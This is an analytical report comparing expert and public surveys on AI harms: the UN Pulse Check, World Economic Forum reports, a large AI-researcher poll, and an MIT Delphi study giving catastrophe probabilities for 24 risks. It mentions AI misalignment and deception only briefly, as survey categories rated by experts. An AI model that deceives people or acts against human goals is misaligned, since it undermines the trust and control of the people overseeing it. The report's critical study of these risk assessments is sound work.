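The United Nations report compares nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group (WEOG) with everyone else. WEOG includes western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The sample had 175 WEOG nationals and 173 others, with nearly the same mix of men and women in each group, so differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to sex. Because the groups are almost the same size, giving them equal weight would hardly change the totals.

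The table shows the share of all respondents who were concerned or very concerned, and the gaps between groups' average ratings, in points on the five-point scale. A positive gap means that people from outside WEOG, or women, were more concerned.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned (%) | Others minus WEOG | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information | 78 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
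| State use in armed conflict | 75 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Discrimination | 67 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Human rights violations | 61 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Wrong information in critical fields | 58 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
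| Environmental harms | 55 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Intellectual property violations | 54 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Harms to labour | 52 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Unintended interactions between AIs | 38 | −0.06 | 0.29 |

Respondents from outside WEOG were more concerned in 12 of the 14 areas, but mostly by small amounts. If answers typically vary by about one point around their group's average, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.2 between two random groups of this size. Only three of the regional gaps are clearly larger than that, those for wrong information in critical fields (such as a misdiagnosis by a medical AI), autonomous actions, and corporate use that harms customers. WEOG respondents gave their highest rating to damaged information, at 4.28, while the others gave theirs to armed conflict, at 4.20.

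Ratings differed among the non-WEOG regions. African and Latin American respondents rated armed conflict at 4.45 and 4.43, well above the WEOG average of 4.03, while respondents from Asia and the Pacific rated it at 3.93. Ratings for human rights followed the same pattern, with Africa and Latin America above WEOG and Asia-Pacific below. For autonomous actions, however, all three regions averaged between 3.31 and 3.33, compared with 2.95 in WEOG. The Latin American averages come from only 30 respondents, and the Eastern European ones from 13.

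Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas. The gap averaged 0.35 points, compared with an average regional gap of 0.13. It was widest on human rights (0.63) and discrimination (0.60) and close to zero on malicious use by criminals and terrorists (0.05).

Technical expertise made little difference to how concerned respondents were. The 127 respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI averaged 3.95 for AI harms overall, and the 221 who did not averaged 4.00. The technical group was less concerned in 11 areas, but the two groups differed by no more than 0.30 in any area.

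Women were more worried than men both among respondents with technical expertise (averaging 4.07 against 3.89) and among those without it (4.17 against 3.82). Technical expertise therefore doesn't explain the gender gap, although more men than women had it (43% against 28%). Men with technical expertise were slightly more worried than other men.

### What the ratings can and cannot show

The organisers invited people they knew or had heard about, and there is no list of the world's AI experts to draw from, so the 348 respondents were not a random sample. About three quarters of them claimed expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology, which probably partly explains why discrimination and human rights scored well above job losses. A poll of 348 hospital managers or trade unionists might have ranked the risks differently. The office did not publish how many people it invited, so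 outsiders cannot work out how many declined.

Such a sample can still show that a concern exists and that informed people in many countries share it. It is also fair evidence that worries about AI are not limited to rich countries. It cannot show what share of all experts are worried, and it does not represent the populations of the 68 countries. Of the 173 respondents from outside WEOG, 38 were living in a WEOG country.

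The concern scale combines probability and severity in one number, so a 4 could come from someone who is nearly certain that voice-cloning fraud will double or from someone who sees a 2% chance that an AI agent will disable a hospital network. The question also covered only harms getting worse, so someone who thought that biased hiring software was already doing terrible damage, and would keep doing the same amount, should strictly have answered "not concerned".

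The United Nations' *Global Risks Perception Survey*, another 2024 questionnaire, asked people in government, universities, business and civil society on five continents separately about the likelihood of global risks, their impact and how they interact. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study of 272 experts, gives probabilities of catastrophe. Estimating probabilities takes more effort, but a government can compare them with its tolerance for other dangers.

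Differences in how groups use the rating scale could explain part of a gap in the Pulse Check, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If some groups tended to give higher ratings whatever the question, the gaps would be about the same in every area. But the gender gap ranges from 0.05 to 0.63, and the regional gap changes sign.

The 18 months that the poll covered ended in November 2025, but nobody can check whether the answers were right, because the organisers did not define "substantially more serious" and a rating of 4 is not a forecast. The Pulse Check is most useful as a record of what worried a well-connected group of experts in May 2024. It had only one round, so it could not bring their views closer together.

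### The survey of opportunities

Three months later the same office ran a companion survey that asked only about benefits. It invited over 1,000 people and received 121 replies from 38 countries from 9 to 21 August 2024. Respondents rated how much AI had already contributed to economic activity, to science and to a list of the UN's development goals, and how much they expected it to contribute in the next three years. The scale ran from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative impact).

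For richer countries, respondents rated AI's contribution to scientific discovery highest, at 3.31, ahead of economic activity at 3.00. For poorer countries, they rated economic activity highest, at 2.17, and science at 2.08. AI's contribution to reducing inequality came last for richer countries, at 1.43, and scored 1.37 for poorer ones. These experts therefore saw smaller gains for poorer countries, which is consistent with the worry about inequality in the Pulse Check. Only the 78 respondents who said they had relevant knowledge answered for poorer countries, and 27 of them were WEOG nationals.

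Splitting harms and benefits into two surveys made each one shorter, but made it harder to tell how experts weighed one against the other. The office did not ask the 348 people in the May poll whether they thought AI would do more good than harm, so an expert who wants to halt the technology could have given the same answers as one who wants to spread it quickly with better safeguards. The organisers also cannot match the two sets of replies to see whether the most worried people were the least hopeful.

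Polls that ask only about AI's harms miss the benefits that many respondents also see. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists and members of the public by their views of risk and benefit. About 41% of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

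### Researchers and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. The results appeared in March 2026, but the responses were collected only a month or two after those of the Pulse Check. The team reused questions that UK statisticians had asked the British public in 2023.

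The researchers and the public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed only at fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and the researchers put reduced social contact.

They were much further apart on benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, 9% of researchers and 28% of the public said the risks were greater. The comparison is between researchers worldwide and the public in one country, surveyed a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between the answers of UK-based researchers and those of the rest.

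The team also asked what one thing about AI worried each researcher most. Malicious use came first with 11%, then misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and a further 4% named alignment and control, the problem of making AI systems pursue human aims. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in policy. The figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it is a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction may still name misinformation because they see it every day.

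*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Jobs had ranked only 12th of 14 in the Pulse Check. The messages that move people to act may not be about the dangers they think most serious, but an assessment by experts alone could easily give too little attention to a subject that voters care about.

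### Executives and world leaders in 2025

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* includes the latest yearly survey of the Forum's own network of academics, business leaders, officials and civil society figures. The survey uses 1,302 responses from August and September 2025. AI was one of 33 global risks listed, and its rank depended heavily on the question asked.

When respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which placed it eighth. When they rated the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, AI came 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The survey could therefore be used to report that world leaders rank AI near the top of their concerns or near the bottom, depending on which result is cited.

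The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as distant, or as part of other risks on the list. The second explanation matters for any comparison with the Pulse Check because the Forum's survey listed misinformation separately from AI. Misinformation ranked second over two years, and cyber insecurity ranked sixth. The Forum's respondents and the UN's experts may both have worried about fake videos in elections, but only the UN counted this as an AI risk.

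Carrier Management (2026), an insurance publication, said the Forum's results contrasted starkly with the insurer Allianz's 2026 risk barometer, in which cyber incidents ranked first for the fifth year and AI climbed more than any other risk. The contrast may reflect different questions more than different beliefs, since Allianz asks about risks to business and the Forum asks about crises for the world.

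In the World Economic Forum's other survey, run between March and June 2025, over 11,000 business executives in 116 economies chose, from a list of 34 risks, the five most likely to threaten their own country in the next two years. AI ranked first in Kuwait and Viet Nam, second in Saudi Arabia, third in Indonesia and Rwanda, fourth in the United States and fifth in South Korea and Kenya. It was outside the top five in the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Nigeria and South Africa.

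These results rank AI against other dangers, according to the World Economic Forum's description of the question. Ukrainian executives put war first and did not have AI in their top five, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. AI can also rank higher in a country that has few other problems. Delegates to an international panel may therefore agree about AI but have quite different instructions on how much time to give it.

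### Why groups differ

None of these surveys was designed to explain the gaps it found, but their results can still be used to test the usual explanations, at least roughly.

People may worry more about harms they are more exposed to, but in the Pulse Check this probably explains particular gaps, such as the one between women and men over discrimination, better than it explains general levels of concern. Some results fit the explanation. Women differed from men most on human rights and discrimination, and least on criminal and terrorist use, where the two sexes have less obvious reason to expect different treatment. Latin American respondents rated harms to labour at 3.96, against 3.36 in WEOG. Other results fit badly. Women were also much more worried than men about the environment, and the gender gap was wider in WEOG than elsewhere, though it is hard to see why Western women should face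 especially unequal risks from AI. The Eastern European respondents gave military use the lowest rating of any region, even though they answered while Russia was at war with Ukraine, but there were only 13 of them, too few to refute the theory.

Another possibility is that people fear AI more when they distrust the institutions that should control it. The Pulse Check had no question about trust, so it has to be inferred from whom respondents feared. People outside WEOG were barely more worried than WEOG nationals about states harming individuals (a gap of 0.05), but clearly more worried about companies harming customers (0.29). They may distrust companies that are mostly foreign and that their own governments can do little to restrain. Worry about states varied among the non-WEOG regions, though, and Asia-Pacific respondents rated state harm to individuals at 3.57, below the WEOG figure of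 3.80. They may trust their governments more, or some may have been reluctant to criticise them in a UN questionnaire.

Distrust of governments' competence also seems too widespread to explain much of the variation. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost all of the experts polled by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. They were far less certain about where the most advanced AI was heading. In a Pew Research Center survey summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, AI experts were more optimistic than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

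Wider use of AI could raise concern by making failures more visible, or lower it by making the technology familiar. The executives' answers do not show which effect is stronger. AI was among the top five risks in the United States and South Korea but not in the United Kingdom, Japan or Singapore, though all five countries have advanced digital economies. In the Pulse Check, people outside WEOG were more worried than WEOG nationals and also expected AI use to rise faster, averaging 4.31 against 4.17 on a five-point scale. Women were more worried than men but expected a slightly slower rise, averaging 4.19 against 4.27. The expected pace of adoption might therefore contribute to the regional gap in concern, but it cannot explain the gap between women and men.

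Professional training appears to affect hopes more than fears. AI researchers and the British public agreed on the leading harms but disagreed on the benefits, and in the Pulse Check, people who build AI were about as concerned as those who don't. Training may matter more for specialised dangers. One commentator on the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* was surprised that security specialists agreed more about biological risk than biologists in general, including those who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. A plausible explanation is that security specialists spend their careers thinking about attackers, while laboratory scientists know how often experiments fail. But the comparison rests on one person's impression of biologists, whom the institute did not survey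 as a comparison group.

Finally, the groups may differ partly because of who agrees to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues received usable replies from about 4% of those they invited. If researchers who enjoy thinking about AI's social effects were more likely to reply, the true gap between researchers and the public could be larger than the survey suggests. The Forum surveys its own network, and the United Nations began with people who had already chosen to work with it. The bias could also vary by region. For example, a WEOG expert might have joined the Pulse Check through years of committee work, and an African expert through a colleague's referral in the final week. Weighting cannot correct for this, so the surveys are less able to rule out this explanation than the others, although a gender gap in all 14 areas would be hard to explain this way.

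The gaps between subject experts and experienced forecasters are a separate matter, because researchers asked both groups for probabilities and could examine the reasons behind their estimates.

### Agreement about precautions

Experts who rank the risks differently may still want the same precautions. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about such precautions in August 2024. The experts came from five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each expert judged whether 27 measures would reduce disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, mass-casualty threats such as biological weapons, and harmful bias.

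Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the harm, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would work. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before a model's release and 62% to 87% for independent audits before release. When each expert chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, almost two thirds included these audits.

This agreement is wider than any in the surveys of risk. One reason is that an incident report is useful whether the incident is a biased hiring tool or a leaked virus design, so a civil rights lawyer and a biologist can both support reporting without settling which danger is worse. Aviation also offers a familiar model for incident reporting, which several of the experts mentioned. The wording of the survey made agreement easier too. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each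 measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Most real arguments about AI regulation are over those points. Respondents also did not have to weigh the costs, and Uuk and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean support for adopting a measure.

The panel also included few of the people who would have to carry out the measures. Industry experts made up 17% of the 303 people invited but only 8% of those who answered. About 88% of respondents lived in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom, so the survey cannot show whether experts elsewhere would choose the same measures. The group of experts in each field was also small, with only eight specialists in critical infrastructure.

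At least 91% of the experts were counted as considering each measure technically feasible, but that includes everyone who did not tick "not feasible", so the figures are less firm than they look. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, and their comments were more doubtful. Some questioned whether a company could assess a model's risks before training it, when nobody yet knew what the model would be able to do. Others doubted that developers could reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

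## The Delphi study of 272 experts

The surveys described so far questioned people once, and most asked about worries instead of probabilities. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies progress in computing, and the University of Queensland in Australia asked AI experts for probabilities in a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The researchers wanted to know which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who is responsible for dealing with them. They published their results in June 2026.

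### Who took part

The researchers recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and approached professional networks. They could track replies only for the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. Roughly 110 of the 272 experts came through the form or the networks, and the response rate for those routes is unknown.

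To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Most of the panel (228 people) met both conditions. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of the 211 people whose region the researchers recorded were from Europe or North America. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. About two thirds of those who named a type of employer worked for universities or other research organisations. Twelve people worked for governments and nine for companies building the most advanced AI.

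Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. According to MIT, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence data collection or analysis.

### The 24 risks and the severity scale

The list of risks came from MIT's risk repository, which grouped 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The categories range from AI that works less well for some groups of people to "multi-agent risks", such as a chain of failures among AI systems that interact. The domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm and the domain for failures of AI systems themselves have six categories each, while privacy and security has two.

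Any count such as "18 of 24 risks" depends partly on how the compilers divided the risks into categories. For example, "Weapons and cyberattacks" is a single category that covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone hacker with a chatbot. The researchers say that splitting it would have made the survey too long.

Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks. Few people can be specialists in eight subjects, so many of the ratings must have come from generalists.

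For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The researchers defined these levels for ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss (US dollars) | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under 10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million | Election interference |
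| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | 1 million to 100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | 100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

Suppose an expert puts 5 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. That expert sees a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years. If we number the levels from 1 to 5, the same answer has a mean severity of

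0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity, though their best-known results are the chances of catastrophe.

The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have pulled the experts' answers towards it.

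### The most severe risks

Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities came first. This category covers AI abilities, such as deception or weapons development, that could help to cause mass harm. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4). Competitive dynamics, a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, came second at about 17%. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5), then power centralisation at 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) and false information at 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1).

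The researchers calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws simulated panels from the real answers and averages each one. A 95% interval contains the middle 95% of those averages. It reflects how much the result might have changed if somewhat different experts from the same pool had replied, but does not account for mistakes that the whole pool shares. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and power centralisation overlap a good deal, so the order of the leading risks is uncertain even as a description of what experts believe.

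Experts gave AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it did not rank in the top five. False information ranked higher despite a lower chance of catastrophe because its raters put more of their points on the middle and upper levels. A government that cares mostly about the worst outcomes would therefore want a different top five.

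The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimates were lower for every risk, but none fell below 5% and five still exceeded 10%. Three of those five were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation).

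| Risk | Business as usual (%) | Pragmatic mitigations (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 | 44 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 | 12 | 43 |
| Power centralisation | 18 | 11 | 39 |
| Competitive dynamics | 17 | 7 | 59 |
| AI misalignment | 17 | 9 | 47 |

The largest risks fell by the most percentage points. The researchers say this may be because these risks had further to fall, because they are easier to reduce, or because work on them has already started. Comparing relative falls partly corrects for the different starting points, and most of the risks in the table then look alike, except competitive dynamics, whose figure more than halved. One expert explained that companies could ease the race with a little coordination, for example by forming a jointly owned insurer that polices its members, but was less sure about rivalry between countries.

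### Why the 18 figures cannot simply be combined

The study does not give the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens across the 18 risks rated at 10% or more. The researchers did not ask for that number, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated, so readers cannot reliably calculate it by treating the 18 risks as independent.

If the risks were independent, like rolls of separate dice, the chance of escaping all 18 would be at most 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, which is 0.15. The chance of one catastrophe or more would then be at least

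1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The same 18 answers would also fit risks that overlapped completely, so that the less likely catastrophes could happen only when the most likely one did. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5%, the highest single figure.

The risk categories probably overlap a lot. An engineered pandemic that killed two million people could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and also under competitive dynamics if a company had skipped safety tests to beat a rival. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, tells Burnham that competitive dynamics are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Treating competitive dynamics as separate from the disasters they lead to would count the same deaths twice.

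A shared cause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, even when the disasters are different events. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that governments lose control of AI. If they do, each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance of catastrophe, and if they don't, each has a 2% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 44%, roughly half what it would be if the risks were independent.

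Disagreement between experts causes a similar problem. Imagine a panel of two in which one expert gives every risk a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other gives every risk zero, so the average for each risk is 10%. If both think the risks are independent, the first should put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 98% and the second at zero, which average to 49%. Combining the 10% averages in the same way would instead give 85%. The real experts also disagreed sharply about catastrophe, and a different group rated each risk, so we can't reconstruct even one expert's complete set of beliefs from the averages.

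The total is lowest if the risks overlap completely, and it is 85% if they are independent. It could be higher still if one disaster made the others less likely, perhaps by frightening governments into strict controls. That may happen for some pairs of risks, but the effect seems weaker than that of the shared causes. Anyone who accepts the individual figures would naturally put the total somewhere between 21.5% and 85%.

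### Are the probabilities too high?

Most of the objections to the study are reasons to think that its figures are too high, and the researchers accept several of them.

People who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete a long survey about its risks, and the researchers acknowledge that their volunteers may be more concerned than experts in general. Many participants also became co-authors (Burnham counts 188). This may not have changed anyone's answers, but it makes the paper less independent of its panel than a survey report normally is.

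Letting experts rate their own fields may have raised the figures further. Someone who studies AI-assisted cyberattacks knows how such an attack would work, but may also find it easier to imagine. The researchers reply that telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. They admit that using subject experts may have made the estimates less well calibrated, because such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

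One question offers a partial check because it went to the whole panel, asking each expert to pick, from the 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Three of the five most severe risks therefore rank near the top even when people outside those fields have a say. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern. If experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so 26.8% shows a shared tendency but is well short of agreement on what matters most.

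The uneven thresholds in the definition of catastrophe are a more serious problem. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about 10 million dollars or more. At that rate, a million deaths would equal 10 trillion dollars, a hundred times the financial threshold. The researchers also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They built the scale from existing frameworks and tested it on six experts, and they argue that some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale covers 24 risks.

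The experts' comments show how this affected their answers. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each could lose a year's work and the loss would count as catastrophic, even though society as a whole might be flourishing. Another put the catastrophic threshold at 20 billion dollars a year (100 billion spread over five years) and said that AI-assisted scams already exceeded it. Politicians probably take "catastrophe" to mean a single terrible event, but the published averages don't separate such events from losses that accumulate over years.

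Experts also lacked a common baseline for measuring harm. One described a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some groups of patients, so they miss out on transplants and some die. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths as harm or to compare them with what would happen under the likely alternative, a blood test that many of the same patients could not afford. Two experts with identical beliefs about AI could reasonably have chosen different methods, and the second gives a lower estimate.

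The financial scale also has a gap between 10 billion and 100 billion dollars. During the pilot, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars because some risks already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year, but they left the top of the severe level at 10 billion. One expert asked where to put a loss between the two. Experts who rounded such losses up to catastrophic would have given higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

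The short scenario descriptions were another source of noise. For the pragmatic mitigations scenario, one expert assumed controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. Another considered only safety measures and not competition law, so their estimate for power centralisation hardly improved. A third objected to the phrase "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers do not economise on safety. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A figure such as 12% under pragmatic mitigations is therefore an average across different imagined scenarios, and a government could not use it to work out what a particular law would achieve.

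None of the 24 risks fell below 5%, which is also suspicious. The list includes toxic content, which is hard to connect with a million deaths, and AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can feel. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the AI welfare risk would not materialize. Others seem to have rated the danger that people make bad decisions because they wrongly believe AI has feelings. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts because the answers were so inconsistent. The format may have helped keep the estimates from falling lower, because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. Experts may sometimes have given an outcome five points only because they couldn't rule it out.

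Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The researchers reply that one leading tournament counted only events that kill about 800 million people, so its estimates were bound to be lower. They also say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". The point about definitions is sound, but no one asked the same people to make forecasts under both definitions, so how much of the gap it explains is unknown. Agreement within an order of magnitude is a loose test, since estimates of 20% and 2% would pass it.

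How much these objections matter depends on how the figures are used. MIT argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. Those frameworks were written for dams and similar hazards, where engineers have records of past failures. An average of beliefs under a generous definition of catastrophe is a weaker basis for the same rule. Slattery makes a more modest claim to Burnham, that these are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now". The study supports that claim much better, because the claim depends more on the broad order of the risks than on the exact percentages.

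### What moved between rounds and who differed

The researchers have not reported how much the answers changed between rounds, and none of the 14 files in their supplement compares one round with another. Readers can use the MIT AI Risk Repository's interactive page, *AI Priority Risk View*, to compare the two scenarios and the levels of severity, but not the three rounds. We therefore don't know whether the panel's views came closer together, or whether the final averages differ much from those a single-round poll would have produced.

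The sample comments show only that some experts changed their minds. One changed the rating for schools and universities from minimally to "highly vulnerable" to multi-agent risks after reading others' comments on tutoring bots and grading software. Another raised several scores for competitive dynamics after seeing how many disasters could begin with companies cutting corners. Others kept their ratings, including one who considered every kind of organisation highly vulnerable to false information but accepted that this might not be the consensus.

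Two features of the survey could have affected how much experts changed their answers. In later rounds, the form was already filled in with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Experts also received histograms and anonymous comments, and at least some of the comments came with an AI-written summary. One participant disputed a view repeated in the summary on misalignment, that AI has no goals of its own. Experts could read the full comments underneath, but busy people may have read only the summary. *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the online forum post announcing the study, says that the team used language models in the research and to communicate it.

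The published results don't compare experts by region or employer, and the panel could not have supported much of a comparison. The five people from Africa and Latin America would have supplied fewer than two ratings per risk if they claimed expertise in as many fields as the average expert. The Delphi study had better questions about probability than the 2024 United Nations poll, but its panel was much narrower. The poll had enough respondents from outside the Western European and Others Group (WEOG) to compare regions.

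### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts then rated seven kinds of people and organisations from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and on how responsible they are for addressing it. MIT defines vulnerability as exposure (how much someone deals with or depends on AI) combined with sensitivity (how badly the harm would affect them). Responsibility consists of an obligation to act, the skills and resources to do so, and a share in causing the harm.

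For almost every risk, the experts rated the vulnerability of AI users and the wider public at 4 or 5. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly scored 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits and reputational damage but not the harms that fall on users. Providers of computing power, cloud services and data scored about 2 for most risks.

The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and members of the public mostly 2 or 3. They reasoned that a developer can fix a problem once for everybody downstream, while a job applicant rejected by a biased system can do little about it.

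The researchers compare AI with aviation, where most passengers cannot inspect an aircraft and rely on manufacturers and regulators to keep it safe. They argue that aviation has compulsory standards, liability and enforcement to connect the people at risk with the people in charge, while AI has little of the kind. They also argue that companies will not act on their own, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it, and the researchers did not ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost.

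The panel also rated 14 industries. It judged information (which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security to be the most vulnerable across most risks. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. Hotels, restaurants, farming and manufacturing scored 2 or 3 because they use less AI.

The researchers set a consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility, but not for severity. At least 90% of the answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. With 100 experts and a median of 4, for example, at least 90 had to answer 3, 4 or 5, and more than 60 had to answer 4. The supplement, however, gives the second threshold as more than 50%.

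Agreement was much stronger at the top of the scale than in the middle. Among the pairings of a risk and a group with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, against 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This was despite a stricter test at the top, where 90% of the experts had to answer 4 or 5, while answers of 2, 3 and 4 all counted for a median of 3. But the scale hides some disagreement at the top, since two experts who both answer 5 may differ a good deal about how vulnerable a group is.

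### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

The researchers interpret the remaining disagreements on the two questions differently. They think disputes over vulnerability are largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle them. One expert rated property companies far more vulnerable to false information than the rest of the panel did, arguing that large sums pass between many small firms and that fraudsters have already sold houses they don't own. Records of fraud losses by industry would show whether that expert was right.

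The researchers see disputes over responsibility as largely about values. They give the example of whether a company that rents out computing power is responsible when other people's AI systems interact badly. People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether to blame the last party to act or someone further back. The experts' comments include many such arguments. One expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife, which can't be made harmless without becoming useless, and held the user responsible. Another wrote that chatbot makers don't owe call-centre workers new jobs, just as solar panel makers don't owe coal miners new jobs.

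This division is helpful, but the study's definitions make it less clear-cut. Obligation is a question of values, while skills, resources and a share in causing the harm are at least partly questions of fact. One expert argued that infrastructure providers are highly responsible for biased AI because they set the price of the tools that detect it. A researcher could check whether cheaper tools lead to less bias. The researchers regret that they did not ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference.

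Some disputes over vulnerability were about what "vulnerable" means. One expert said users are not vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, because the attacks hit developers and deployers, even though users suffer the consequences. Another said regulators cannot be vulnerable to a failure of regulation, because they are the ones who failed and the failure does not hurt them.

Experts disagreed most about the severity of risks for which history offers the least evidence, such as misaligned AI, and they remained far apart after three rounds of anonymous comments. To make progress on these disagreements, the researchers suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

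## Forecasting tournaments and structured debate between opposing camps

The 272 experts in the Delphi study read one another's comments, but the published results do not show whether this brought their estimates closer together. Two experiments by the Forecasting Research Institute do show whether estimates converged. In each, people who worry a great deal about AI spent weeks or months exchanging arguments with people who worry much less.

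### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger experiment, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats to humanity in general.

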